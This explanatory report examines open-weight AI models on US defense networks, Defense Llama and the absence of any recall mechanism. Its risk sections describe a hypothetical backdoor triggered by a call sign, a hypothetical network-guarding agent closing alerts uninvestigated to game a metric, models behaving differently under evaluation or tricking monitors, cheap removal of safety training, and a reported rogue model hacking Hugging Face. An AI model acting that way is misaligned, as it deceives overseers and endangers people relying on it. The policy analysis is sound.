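# Open-weight AI models in US defense and intelligence networks, and the lack of a central recall

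## What open-weight models are and how they reached defense contractors

An open-weight model is an AI model that its maker publishes as a file, which anyone may download, run on their own computers and alter. Since November 2024, US military and intelligence agencies and their contractors have brought such models onto their own networks, including networks that carry secret information, with the makers' public approval. They use the models to summarize aircraft maintenance documents, write intelligence reports and help plan operations. The first models they adopted with such approval were Meta's Llama family. Nvidia, OpenAI and several smaller companies now publish others.

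Once an agency or contractor has a copy, the maker cannot see how it uses the model or take the model back. No public register lists the copies. Some people in the field see this independence from the supplier as the main reason to choose such models. Others worry about what happens if someone finds a serious fault after many organisations have installed the same model. Still others think the government can find and remove the copies itself.

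### Weights, copies and recalls

A language model takes some text, predicts the next word, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The predictions depend on the model's weights, the learned numbers often likened to its brains, as Goldman (2025) notes in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model on suitable hardware without dealing further with the company that trained it.

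The best-known AI companies mostly keep their models' weights private. Customers of these closed models send a prompt through an interface and get a response back. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts this arrangement with models that users download whole. A government customer may also receive a closed model as a controlled installation on its own network, but the maker still does not publish the weights. Open-weight models are ones that "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure", according to NVIDIA's 2026 open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Companies and officials often call these models "open source", though some licences are more restrictive than that term implies. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* responds to the question of whether Llama is open source by describing its licence as a "bespoke commercial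 license", with limits on what users may do.

Organisations that want an open-weight model for specialised work usually modify it, most often by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. In the simplest form, engineers pair questions with the answers they want, and a training program adjusts the weights slightly, many times over, to make those answers more probable. The result is a new file of weights for a model that keeps most of the original's abilities. The original is called the base model and the new version is called a derived model.

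Compressing a model also creates a new version of it. Reflection AI, a New York company, released several versions of its model Beam at once in October 2026. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) explains that some of these are quantized, meaning that they store information in smaller units so that the model needs less hardware, which somewhat reduces quality. An organisation that fine-tunes a compressed version has a model two steps away from the original. The record of the base model and those steps is the model's lineage.

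Nothing in the file forces anyone to keep that record, though Meta asks for some of it. Anyone who distributes a product built on Llama must display the words "Built with Llama" and pass on the licence. For recent versions, the name of any distributed model made using Llama must also begin with "Llama". The next user therefore learns that Llama was used, but the FAQ mentions no duty to tell Meta about a copy or a derived model. It also says Meta has no access to what people put into a downloaded model or get out of it.

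Withdrawal means stopping the use of a model in one place and deleting it there. Any holder, meaning a company or agency with the weights on its own systems, can do this with its own copy as part of its ordinary work. A recall is withdrawal from every holder, with one party starting the process and checking that it is complete. The reason for a recall would be a dangerous flaw, which is a fault in the model's behaviour that is found after release and makes continued use unsafe. One example is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

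A recall needs a list of holders, a way to reach them and a way to confirm that they have acted. Taking down a model's download page provides none of these. Meta no longer offers Llama 3.1 70B through its usual download process and points users to a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B, but this does not affect copies people have already downloaded. Meta's FAQ lists more than ten other companies that host or distribute Llama models, including Amazon, Microsoft and Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

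Military networks make the problem harder. The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) runs NIPRNet, an unclassified network connected to the internet, as well as SIPRNet for classified material and JWICS for top-secret material. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026), which covers a security incident on the unclassified network, explains that SIPRNet and JWICS are air-gapped, or cut off from outside networks. A model's maker therefore cannot correct or delete it on those networks from outside, and someone with access has to do it from within.

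The Pentagon grades cloud systems by Impact Level, which sets how sensitive their data may be. Level 6 covers secret data. "Level 7" is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

### Meta's approval of November 2024

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits using the model for activities that carry a risk of death or bodily harm. The first entry under that heading covers "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", as well as work on materials subject to US arms-export rules. People could still ignore the ban, and in autumn 2024 reports surfaced that Chinese researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had used Llama to build a tool with possible military applications.

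On 4 November 2024 Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that the company was making its Llama models available to US government agencies, "including those that are working on defense and national security applications", and to private companies supporting their work. He named 14 partners. Six sell cloud services or business software (Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, IBM, Snowflake and Databricks), three are consultancies (Deloitte, Booz Allen and Accenture Federal Services), three are defense contractors (Lockheed Martin, Leidos and Anduril), and two build data and AI systems for government customers (Palantir and Scale AI).

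In Clegg's examples, these partners hold and use the model in different ways. Amazon and Microsoft host Llama on secure clouds for government customers. IBM provides it to national-security agencies in data centres that the agencies manage themselves. Lockheed Martin uses it in its internal "AI Factory" to write code, analyse data and help with business processes. Oracle builds on it to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians can diagnose faults faster. To delete Llama from all of these places, cloud operators, agency technicians and a weapons manufacturer's software staff would each have to remove it separately.

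Meta's announcement is much clearer about its partners than about the terms. Clegg's post does not mention the acceptable use policy or set terms for an exception to it. It leaves open whether a contractor outside the list of 14 may rely on the announcement, which military uses remain off limits, and whether Meta can take the permission back. The nearest thing to a condition is a statement that countries using AI for national security have a responsibility to do so ethically and in line with international law. Meta's FAQ adds no rules for military use, only a procedure. A government agency or government partner with a use that the policy prohibits may email Meta a detailed request, which Meta will consider "on a case-by-case basis". The FAQ is stricter about critical infrastructure, which no company may use Llama to operate, whatever government certification it has.

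The ban remained in the Llama 3 policy on Meta's developer site well into 2026, and neither the announcement nor the FAQ explains how it fits with the permission. An outsider cannot tell from these documents who has Meta's consent or for what uses.

### Defense Llama, a derived model

The clearest public example of what contractors did with this permission came the same day, when Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers, introduced Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 for military and intelligence users. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils 'Defense Llama' large language model for national security users* describes the model as the product of the preceding year's work and already in experimental and operational use in classified settings, so the work was well under way before the public approval. Meta evidently knew about it, since Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024) presents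 the model as a collaboration that included Meta and quotes Meta's chief strategy officer praising it.

Dan Tadross, Scale's head of federal delivery and a Marine Corps reservist, told DefenseScoop that Scale built it because government users had put ordinary commercial models on secure networks and found that the models still refused to answer questions about warfare. Developers train models to refuse such questions because the general public will use them. Tadross said a military officer who is told "You should seek a diplomatic solution" during a planning exercise has no use for the tool and will slam the laptop shut.

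Scale began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on questions paired with the desired answers. The training data drew on military doctrine, international humanitarian law (the law of war) and policies that reflect the Pentagon's rules for armed conflict and its ethical principles for AI. The company then worked on the model's tone, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the textbook version of that technique, people judge a model's answers, and training adjusts its weights to make the answers they favour more likely. Tadross described a similar process, in which a person sees a response and supplies the one they would have preferred. Many of the examples followed the intelligence agencies' existing style guides for their own reports, and the finished model writes in the style of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

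The remaining aim was to reduce refusals, and Tadross demonstrated the result on Donovan, Scale's platform for government customers, which showed Defense Llama's answers next to those of another commercial model. One question asked which munition a planner should choose to destroy a hardened structure while limiting damage to a nearby civilian facility. Defense Llama gave a long reply that mentioned the hardness of the target, the distance to the civilians, the surroundings and the time available. The other model returned an apology, a statement that the question was outside its scope and a suggestion to look elsewhere. On a second question, about the tactics Iran had used against coalition forces, the other model refused again, while Defense Llama produced several paragraphs on missiles, cyber operations, intelligence gathering, terrorist groups and naval forces.

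The demonstration is weak evidence of quality because the seller ran it on its own platform and only Tadross vouched for the answer about Iran. DefenseScoop does not identify the other model, so readers cannot tell from the comparison how much Defense Llama differed from Llama 3. The comparison does show that a contractor can loosen the refusals a model's maker built in. Meta therefore ran its safety tests of Llama 3 on a model that behaves differently from the one military planners were using.

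Scale offers the model only in controlled government environments inside Donovan. Tadross said that some users came from combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a function such as transport. He would not say which classified networks carried the model or which units used it. Scale also advertised it for integration into command-and-control platforms, intelligence analysis tools and decision-support systems, whose users may never see the name Llama. A later Scale product page, *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, describes custom models built on Llama 3 but does not give their number. According to the page, Scale tests them on its own Pentagon-specific benchmarks.

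### Wider access and more suppliers

In November 2024 a Meta representative told Mobile World Live that government agencies and contractors in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would also have access to the company's models. With the United States, these countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

The next large step came on 5 August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in two sizes. The company had long kept its best models closed. Any contractor could now download an OpenAI model and run it on a disconnected machine.

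Meta extended its arrangements twice more in September 2025. On 22 September the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, opened Llama to every federal department and agency. GSA (2025) said the arrangement would spare agencies from negotiating individually. Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025) emphasised that agencies would keep full control over how their data is processed and stored.

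The other extension, announced in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025), added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that governments can fine-tune Llama on their own sensitive data, host it at various levels of classification and install it on devices in the field. He set out no terms either, beyond saying that Meta would consider further countries in consultation with the US government. His list of 19 partner companies ends with "and others", so even Meta no longer presented its published list as complete.

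On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon made open-weight models part of its own supply plans. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI products on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 "for lawful operational use". Nvidia and Reflection joined as the suppliers of open models. TechSpot reported that Nvidia's agreement centres on Nemotron, a family of models for software agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Reflection had not yet released any models.

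Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CNBC that the department wanted several providers because relying on one partner had proved irresponsible, a reference to its break with Anthropic, the maker of the closed model Claude. He called open source "a new effort here at the department", which may be true of agreements at this level, but people had already been using Defense Llama on classified networks for at least eighteen months under arrangements made by a contractor.

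The Pentagon gave neither prices nor arrival dates for the models. Breaking Defense learned that some of the companies already had contracts, while others were still settling details. In July, the Office of Senator Warren, in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), pressed the department about the agreements and about what it tells Congress and the public about its use of the tools.

On 30 June 2026 Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts, introduced a product that runs Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models on air-gapped agency systems. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that agencies can train the models on their own data, keep refining them with feedback from daily work, and own the resulting weights. The examples in the announcement were mostly civilian, such as food safety and highways. An agency that trains its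 own version holds a model that no one outside its systems, including Nvidia, ever needs to see.

Reflection unveiled Beam on 5 October and published the weights on 16 October, along with recipes for fine-tuning and tools for measuring how a customised version differs from the original in ability and safety guardrails. The model has about 500 billion parameters and matched GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model from July, in the company's own tests. FutureSearch, which had been forecasting the release date, noted that the White House had meanwhile exempted American open-weight models from pre-release security reviews. Forlini lists the War Department among the customers that Reflection has agreed to supply, but there appears to be no public report that Beam had reached a Pentagon network by December 2026.

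Most Pentagon staff who use generative AI use closed models. GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified portal, had drawn more than 1.3 million users by May 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that at the end of August it offered Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Open-weight models are used in less visible places, and the department is still deciding how to organise commercial AI there. In a memorandum dated 27 October 2026, Michael ordered an advisory board to study how commercial AI and cloud services get onto classified networks. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that the board's recommendations must also cover governance, including the management of AI models.

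Contractors have not waited for the outcome. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (1 December 2026) described a small open model that the company fine-tuned for a War Department customer to write intelligence reports. Scale claims that the model outperforms workflows built on the most advanced models at less than 1% of the cost, but the post gives no test data. Scale also reports using further training to make Nvidia's Nemotron harder to misuse, roughly the reverse of what it had done to Llama 3. One Nemotron model's risk score on Scale's own benchmark for national-security and public-safety dangers fell from 25.8 to 15.3.

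The intelligence-writing model is small enough for portable devices, so officers can use it in the field when they have no communications. Scale does not name the base model or say how many devices have a copy.

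## The case for models that no supplier can switch off

Scale AI's intelligence-writing model for portable devices works without any link to the company that made it. Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, several defense start-ups and senior Pentagon officials see that independence as a reason to choose open-weight models. A supplier that cannot reach a model cannot withdraw it, change it or limit its use, so they consider a maker's power of recall a weakness in a military system. Most of these companies publish open models or sell the chips and software that run them.

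### Who sets the rules

Emil Michael concluded from the Pentagon's break with Anthropic that the military's rules and policies cannot be "in the hands of one private company" (Toh and Mullins, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, 2026). The department had insisted that defense software be available for "all lawful purposes" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Congress, the courts and the chain of command already limit what US forces may do. A supplier's usage policy adds limits that nobody in government wrote, and a model trained to follow that policy may refuse a lawful request in the middle of an operation.

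Palantir made a broader version of the argument in a nine-point post on X about "AI sovereignty", its term for an institution's control of its own AI. "Controlling your weights is controlling your fate," the company wrote in the fourth point, quoted in The Next Web's *Palantir's 'AI sovereignty' manifesto is a war on how AI makes money*. Palantir also warned that an institution without this control gives others control of its future choices, which they will probably exploit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Palantir CEO Slams OpenAI, Anthropic Over AI Token Economy*.

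An incident in July 2026 gives the argument some practical support. CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* reports that after a rogue OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, the US-based model-sharing company said it had to defend itself with a Chinese open model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but a military cyber unit could run into the same restrictions. The incident also bears on Clegg's 2024 argument that the United States should want American open models to prevail over Chinese ones.

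US lawmakers alarmed by the same attack proposed a law requiring a "kill switch" for AI models. Palantir's reasoning counts against putting one in a military system, because anyone who gained control of the switch could shut the system down while troops were relying on it.

### Working without a link home

In Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller*, Dan Tadross of Scale AI makes the military argument from his experience as a Marine. He said that in a war against an enemy with advanced electronic warfare, he could not radio back to the mainland or even to a forward post. He suggested a smaller model that could run on a laptop, so that units would not be "taking the data center with you to the first island chain", the line of islands off China's coast from Japan to the Philippines.

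When a model runs on a laptop, the device holds the weights, the user's question and any documents the question refers to, and its own processor computes the answer. An enemy therefore has no connection to jam or intercept. But a laptop cannot hold a model with hundreds of billions of weights, because the memory a model needs grows with the number of weights. Smaller models know less and reason less well, so developers fine-tune them for a narrow range of work.

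On 18 August 2026, the start-up EdgeRunner AI and the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center announced EdgeRunner-Camo, a model that runs locally in air-gapped environments. They fine-tuned it on Army data, including some from CamoGPT, an existing Army system. For unclassified data that still needed protection, they used a training environment approved for Impact Level 5. Tyler Saltsman, EdgeRunner's chief executive, said the War Department and its partners need models that they can use "in air-gapped environments away from the cloud". The announcement, carried by Intelligence Community News as *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*, also promises "unlimited and unmetered" use, since nobody charges for each request.

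EdgeRunner claims that the model cut error rates by up to 37% on six Army-specific tests. A cut of that size would take a model from 30 wrong answers per 100 questions to about 19. The 37% figure is the best of the six results, and the partnership that trained the model also created the tests.

Models from larger companies attract the same interest. *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), a notice from Georgetown University's research centre CSET about a WIRED article, describes their appeal to the military and its contractors as "secure, offline, and customizable AI systems".

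### What an agency keeps under the Palantir plan

Palantir's June 2026 plan to build custom models from Nvidia's Nemotron is the most developed commercial offer of this kind. According to Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments*, an agency trains and refines its version on its own air-gapped systems, and keeps its data, the machines and full ownership of the customised weights.

NVIDIA writes that these weights encode an agency's "operational knowledge". If an agency trains a model on thousands of past food-safety inspections, for example, the weights reflect which details its inspectors treated as warning signs, knowledge that is hard to extract in any other form. Under Palantir's plan the agency keeps the weights, whereas a customer who fine-tunes a closed model through its maker's service usually cannot take the result with them when the contract ends.

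The agency also does not pay by the token, the small chunk of text that AI companies use as a billing unit. It pays for hardware and software, however many requests it makes. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has repeatedly attacked token pricing, and The Next Web points out that his company earns its money by installing software inside customers' own systems.

That software limits what the agency owns. Palantir's proprietary programs decide which data the model may see, enforce the isolation and keep the audit records. In theCUBE Research's *Open Model, Closed Environment*, Amit Eyal Govrin, whose consultancy advises on this kind of system, writes that customers could increasingly copy the model and run it without the vendor, but could not do the same with Palantir's software. He adds that the whole arrangement depends on Nvidia's chips. An agency that left Palantir would still have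 the model's weights, but it would need another way to control the model's access to data before it could use them safely.

Toh and Mullins describe a similar arrangement in the Maven Smart System, a platform US forces use to find and strike targets. Taxpayers paid for its development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Toh and Mullins agree with Michael that the military depends too much on a few companies, but they want the government to rebuild its own capacity to develop and oversee AI, starting with the data systems that feed the models. Replacing a closed model in Maven with an open one would leave that larger dependence in place. Some European governments already apply the sovereignty argument to Palantir. France's foreign intelligence service dropped the company for a domestic rival, according to The Next Web.

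### A version that stays as tested

Copies that nobody outside can change are also easier to test. Unless someone with access alters the weights, a model that a test team approves in March will be the same in December. The maker of an online service can put a new model behind an old name, and the team's results may then no longer apply. In an essay reproduced in Neowin's *Mark Zuckerberg explains why open source AI is good for developers*, Meta's chief executive wrote that many organisations do not want to depend on models "they cannot run and control themselves". Fixed weights remove one large source of change, though answers still vary with the instructions and documents that a user supplies.

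This advantage conflicts with the one that Nvidia and Palantir advertise most, which is that a model can keep learning from daily work. Each round of training changes the model, so tests run in March do not cover the version in use in December. An agency can have both advantages only if it tests every retrained version as a new release, which takes staff and time.

A frozen model also falls behind. Michael told reporters in September 2026 that the leader among AI companies changes every month, "maybe every week", according to Vincent. An agency that keeps a version because it is predictable misses later improvements until it is ready to test a newer one.

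### Several suppliers

For Michael, that pace of change is the main reason to have more than one supplier. He called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, regardless of the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. If that model had fallen behind its rivals, troops would have been stuck with it. Breaking Defense reported that he also gave "diversity of supply" as the reason for including both open-source and proprietary companies in the May 2026 agreements.

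Changing suppliers has become faster. Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic* reports that, according to companies new to the field, the military now brings them onto secret and top-secret systems in less than three months, down from 18 months or longer. Federal News Network's June 2026 commentary, *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI*, welcomes the spread of contracts as a check on private power but concedes that systems from many companies are harder to fit together.

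An agency with several suppliers can still be relying on closed models. The replacements that Michael praised on Maven were OpenAI's ChatGPT, which he said users liked better than Anthropic's model, and xAI's Grok, which he said they found faster. Open weights add a different protection, because several companies can supply the same model. For example, an agency in a dispute with one of the companies supplying Llama could move to another without changing models or repeating its fine-tuning.

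Open weights also protect a holder when the maker changes its plans. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Meta's commitment to openness became less clear over the preceding year as it mixed open and proprietary releases. In August 2026, Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough for a laptop, and said it planned to publish the weights of its most advanced model as well. Those who already held Llama kept it throughout that period, but they depended entirely on Meta for a successor.

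### Whether openness makes a model safer

Supporters also claim that open models are safer because outsiders can examine them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that safety and security are "frankly enhanced with open-source", according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and about 20 other signatories published the open letter on open weights. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) also lists Palantir among its backers. According to CNA, the signatories wrote that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas many researchers can study an open model and find its vulnerabilities.

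Having a model's weights helps reviewers examine it, although nobody can learn much by reading billions of numbers. Reviewers instead run the model on large sets of test questions and study its answers, and some also measure what happens inside it as it works. With the weights on their own machines, they can do this as often as they like without the maker's permission, and the maker can't change the model halfway through. Reviewers of a closed model usually see only its answers, on terms the maker sets.

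The benefit is smaller for a military user for two reasons. First, The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* explains that makers of open-weight models do not necessarily release the training data. Reviewers therefore often cannot check what a model learned from, and some hidden flaws are very hard to find by testing alone. Second, researchers can examine the Nemotron that Nvidia publishes, but not the version that an agency has trained on its own sensitive data. EdgeRunner calls its Army model "open-weight", yet its announcement mentions distribution only through its own platform and other systems for national-security partners. Staff with access have to test these versions themselves, because outside researchers' work covers only the base model.

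Finding a flaw is also separate from removing it. Suppose a university team discovers that a Nemotron model ignores its safety instructions whenever a document contains a certain phrase. The team publishes its finding, and Nvidia trains a corrected version and posts it for download. Openness has helped so far, but the faulty version is still running wherever someone installed it. Each holder has to hear about the problem, work out which of its own models came from the faulty one, repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected version, test the result, install it and delete the old file. On an air-gapped network, someone also has to carry the new file in.

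NVIDIA writes that visibility lets developers refine models to fix such problems. They can do this in the next version, but copies of the previous one remain unchanged. The letter's signatories come closer to admitting this in the text reprinted in IT-Online's *Tech leaders clash over open source AI* (2026), where they accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and can't be controlled once released.

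### What a contract could provide instead

Much of this case depends on having a local copy of the model, which its maker can supply under contract without publishing the model. OpenAI has done this for US national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons safety. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told an interviewer that security was critical for both sides because the laboratories' data is very sensitive, and the resulting system does not need to connect to anything outside a secure perimeter, according to Nextgov.

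An agency can therefore run a model offline without public weights. It can also freeze a tested version of a closed model if the contract lets it refuse updates. A contract can also let an agency train a closed model on its own data and own the result, although the maker has to agree to leave the weights, its most valuable asset, with the customer. The Pentagon can buy from several suppliers whether or not any of them publishes weights.

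Outside review of the base model depends on publishing its weights, as does the freedom to move the same model from one host to another. Publication also gives some protection against being cut off. A maker cannot remotely disable a model on an air-gapped network, whether open or closed, but the maker of a closed model can decline to renew the contract, refuse uses it dislikes or stop supplying technical help. A holder of public weights may still have to follow licence terms, as Llama's users do, but it needs no renewal to keep the model running and can hire another company to maintain it.

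The maker's absence is a drawback for the agency too. A supply contract can require both sides to keep a list of installations and delete the installed copies on request. When a contractor downloads a model without such a contract, nobody has to make that list unless the agency asks for it.

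## The case that a model nobody can recall is a danger

Critics of irreversible release argue that if nobody has a list of installations, a warning about a fault may never reach everyone who needs it. Some serious faults come to light only when a model is already in use, and the maker of an open-weight model can then only publish a warning. In a war, someone may act on a faulty answer before the warning arrives, and several systems built on the same base model may fail at the same time.

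The argument draws on two groups. Researchers who study open-weight models argue that a release cannot be undone, though they mostly have criminals and hostile states in mind. Critics of military AI, notably at the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that advocates ethical use of AI, argue that wrong answers can kill people. These critics often object just as strongly to closed models.

### Enemy misuse and faults in one's own copies

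Anyone, including a hostile army, can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an earlier experiment that undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. Most official warnings about open weights concern this danger. For example, the passage in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) on risks that spread "irreversibly once weights are released" is about misuse.

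OpenAI raised the same danger when it released its own open-weight models. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that determined attackers could retrain the models for harm "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access". OpenAI also has no such control over copies held by friendly users.

The two dangers call for different remedies. A warning from the maker is useless against an attacker, who wants the harmful behaviour. It can work for a US agency that wants to be rid of a fault in its model, if it arrives in time and the agency knows which of its systems to check. The danger from an agency's own copies therefore depends more on delay and poor records than on anyone's bad intentions.

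### Faults that appear after release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model that it ran for its customers. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written. OpenAI had no comparable way to undo that release.

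Excessive flattery could also do harm in a headquarters. An officer who asks a planning assistant to find the weak points in an attack plan may get praise for the plan instead. Staff might not notice the pattern until several plans had failed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts, states, "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled." It acknowledges that outside scrutiny makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find a harmful flaw. But once someone finds one, a company that hosts a closed model can install a fix for all its customers at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update.

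### Sabotage and deception

A backdoor is the flaw military users have most reason to fear, because an enemy can choose when to use it. Suppose a saboteur slips examples into a model's training data that teach it to leave troop movements out of its summaries whenever a message contains a certain radio call sign. An intelligence unit would get accurate summaries in every test, because no tester would think to type the call sign. On the day of an attack, the enemy would put the call sign in its own radio traffic.

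Open-weight models offer more places to plant a backdoor. Casper and colleagues point out that these models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries, which makes it easier for one person along the way to introduce one. A contractor that downloads a compressed version of a model depends on the honesty of whoever compressed it, as well as on the original maker. It would take experiments to find out whether a backdoor would survive the contractor's own fine-tuning.

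An enemy can also exploit a weakness that nobody planted. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue that using commercial models in military systems gives attackers new ways in, because the public can use the same underlying models. If the model is open, an enemy can download the same base model and search on its own machines for inputs that mislead it, without the maker noticing. The three nevertheless call the case for limiting the release of weights "unsubstantiated", because attackers can extract a lot from a closed model by querying it. They suggest that both open and closed commercial models may need to be kept out of military AI.

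Harmful goals are harder to demonstrate. Training could give a model an aim that conflicts with its users' wishes, and the model could behave well in tests but differently in service. For example, a software agent that guards a military network might report every intrusion during trials, then mark alerts as resolved without investigating them once in service, because its training had rewarded a low number of open cases. Officers would see few open alerts and could miss real intrusions.

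There is some evidence that tests can miss such behaviour. According to the AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to suit. This applies to closed models too. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes loss of control over AI more likely than closed release does, and left that risk out of their framework. However, they list the ability to trick monitoring systems as one of the flaws that can spread from a base model to the products built on it.

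### Defense Llama's advice on bombs

A model can give wrong advice even if nobody has sabotaged it and it has no hidden aim. For example, it might consistently underestimate how far bomb fragments travel, leading every planner who consults it to set the safe distance too short.

The only detailed public criticism of a military open-weight model's answers concerns Defense Llama, Scale AI's version of Llama 3. In November 2024, The Intercept (2024) asked munitions experts about an example on Scale's website. In it, a fictional user asked which JDAMs (kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones) an F-35B could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while minimising collateral damage. The model's advertised answer suggested three guided bombs, weighing from 500 to 2,000 pounds.

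Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb-disposal technician, found that the answer named the wrong warhead variant for two of the bombs and implied that the United States has a 500-pound bomb for penetrating hardened targets, which it does not. Other experts objected that the model should have questioned the request. Asking for a JDAM rules out the weapons that planners generally use to limit collateral damage, and choosing a weapon sensibly requires knowing more about the building than that it is concrete. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, director of Armament Research Services, thought the answer would be most dangerous in the hands of an analyst without munitions training, who would be less likely to question the technical details.

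Scale replied that the image only showed that a customised model can respond to military questions, and it added a caption reading "for demo purposes only". A spokesperson called it ridiculous to treat a hypothetical website example as the output of a deployed model. The objection is fair in that the experts never tested the product itself. Still, Scale had advertised the model as accurate and then published an example with errors that a specialist could spot. Scale did not answer when The Intercept asked whether Pentagon customers use the model as the advertisement showed.

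The example also doesn't show where the errors came from. If Llama 3 itself confuses bomb variants, other military tools built on it may do the same. If Scale's fine-tuning introduced the confusion, the fault may be limited to Scale's version. Anyone deciding how widely to withdraw the model would need to know the source of the errors.

### Harm before the warning

Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, told The Intercept in 2024 that no US unit was choosing weapons with a language model like this one. Commercial models have since moved closer to such decisions. Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, said in *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, an August 2026 Democracy Now! interview, that the War Department had confirmed using Claude, a closed model, for targeting through Palantir's Maven. In a recording played on the programme, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command,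 said that AI tools could cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

Khlaaf doubts that the human decision is much protection. People under time pressure tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it, a tendency called automation bias. She cited an Associated Press investigation of Israel's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic. A model mistranslated a word for "payment" as "payload", which put people on a target list. Someone caught that error, but she expects others to get through.

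She also described targeting as a chain of AI systems, each feeding the next. Suppose one system translates a message, another matches the speaker to a person, and a third ranks that person as a target. The staff who see the ranking may never see the original message. By the time the maker of the translation model warns of a fault, officers may have acted on its errors many times and may not know which decisions to revisit.

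Her estimate that the basic accuracy of these systems is 30 to 60% needs more caution, because she did not name the tests and accuracy varies greatly with the task. Her examples show how quickly a wrong answer can cause harm in war, but they involve closed models or models she did not identify, so they do not show that open-weight models cause more harm.

### Shared faults

Tse and colleagues warn that when many products rely on a few open base models, unresolved flaws can cause "correlated and cascading failures". Their warning carries some weight because Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models, co-developed their framework.

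Suppose, for illustration, that two analysis tools each miss one threat in 20. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss only about one threat in 400, so an officer who consults both is much safer than one who relies on a single tool. But if both tools come from the same base model and share the flaw behind their misses, they will miss the same threats, and an officer who consults both will still miss one in 20. The officer may also trust the result more because two apparently separate tools agreed.

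Closed models can also fail together. A fault in Google's Gemini could affect everyone who uses it through the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. Tse and colleagues credit open weights with reducing dependence on any single point of failure. An agency spreads its risk if it uses open models from several makers, but it may not if it uses six tools derived from Llama.

### Compared with what?

Supporters of open weights reply that what matters about these dangers is marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It concluded that it would not, because existing open models already came close to matching its abilities there. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency,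 found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended building the capacity to monitor them and to act if necessary.

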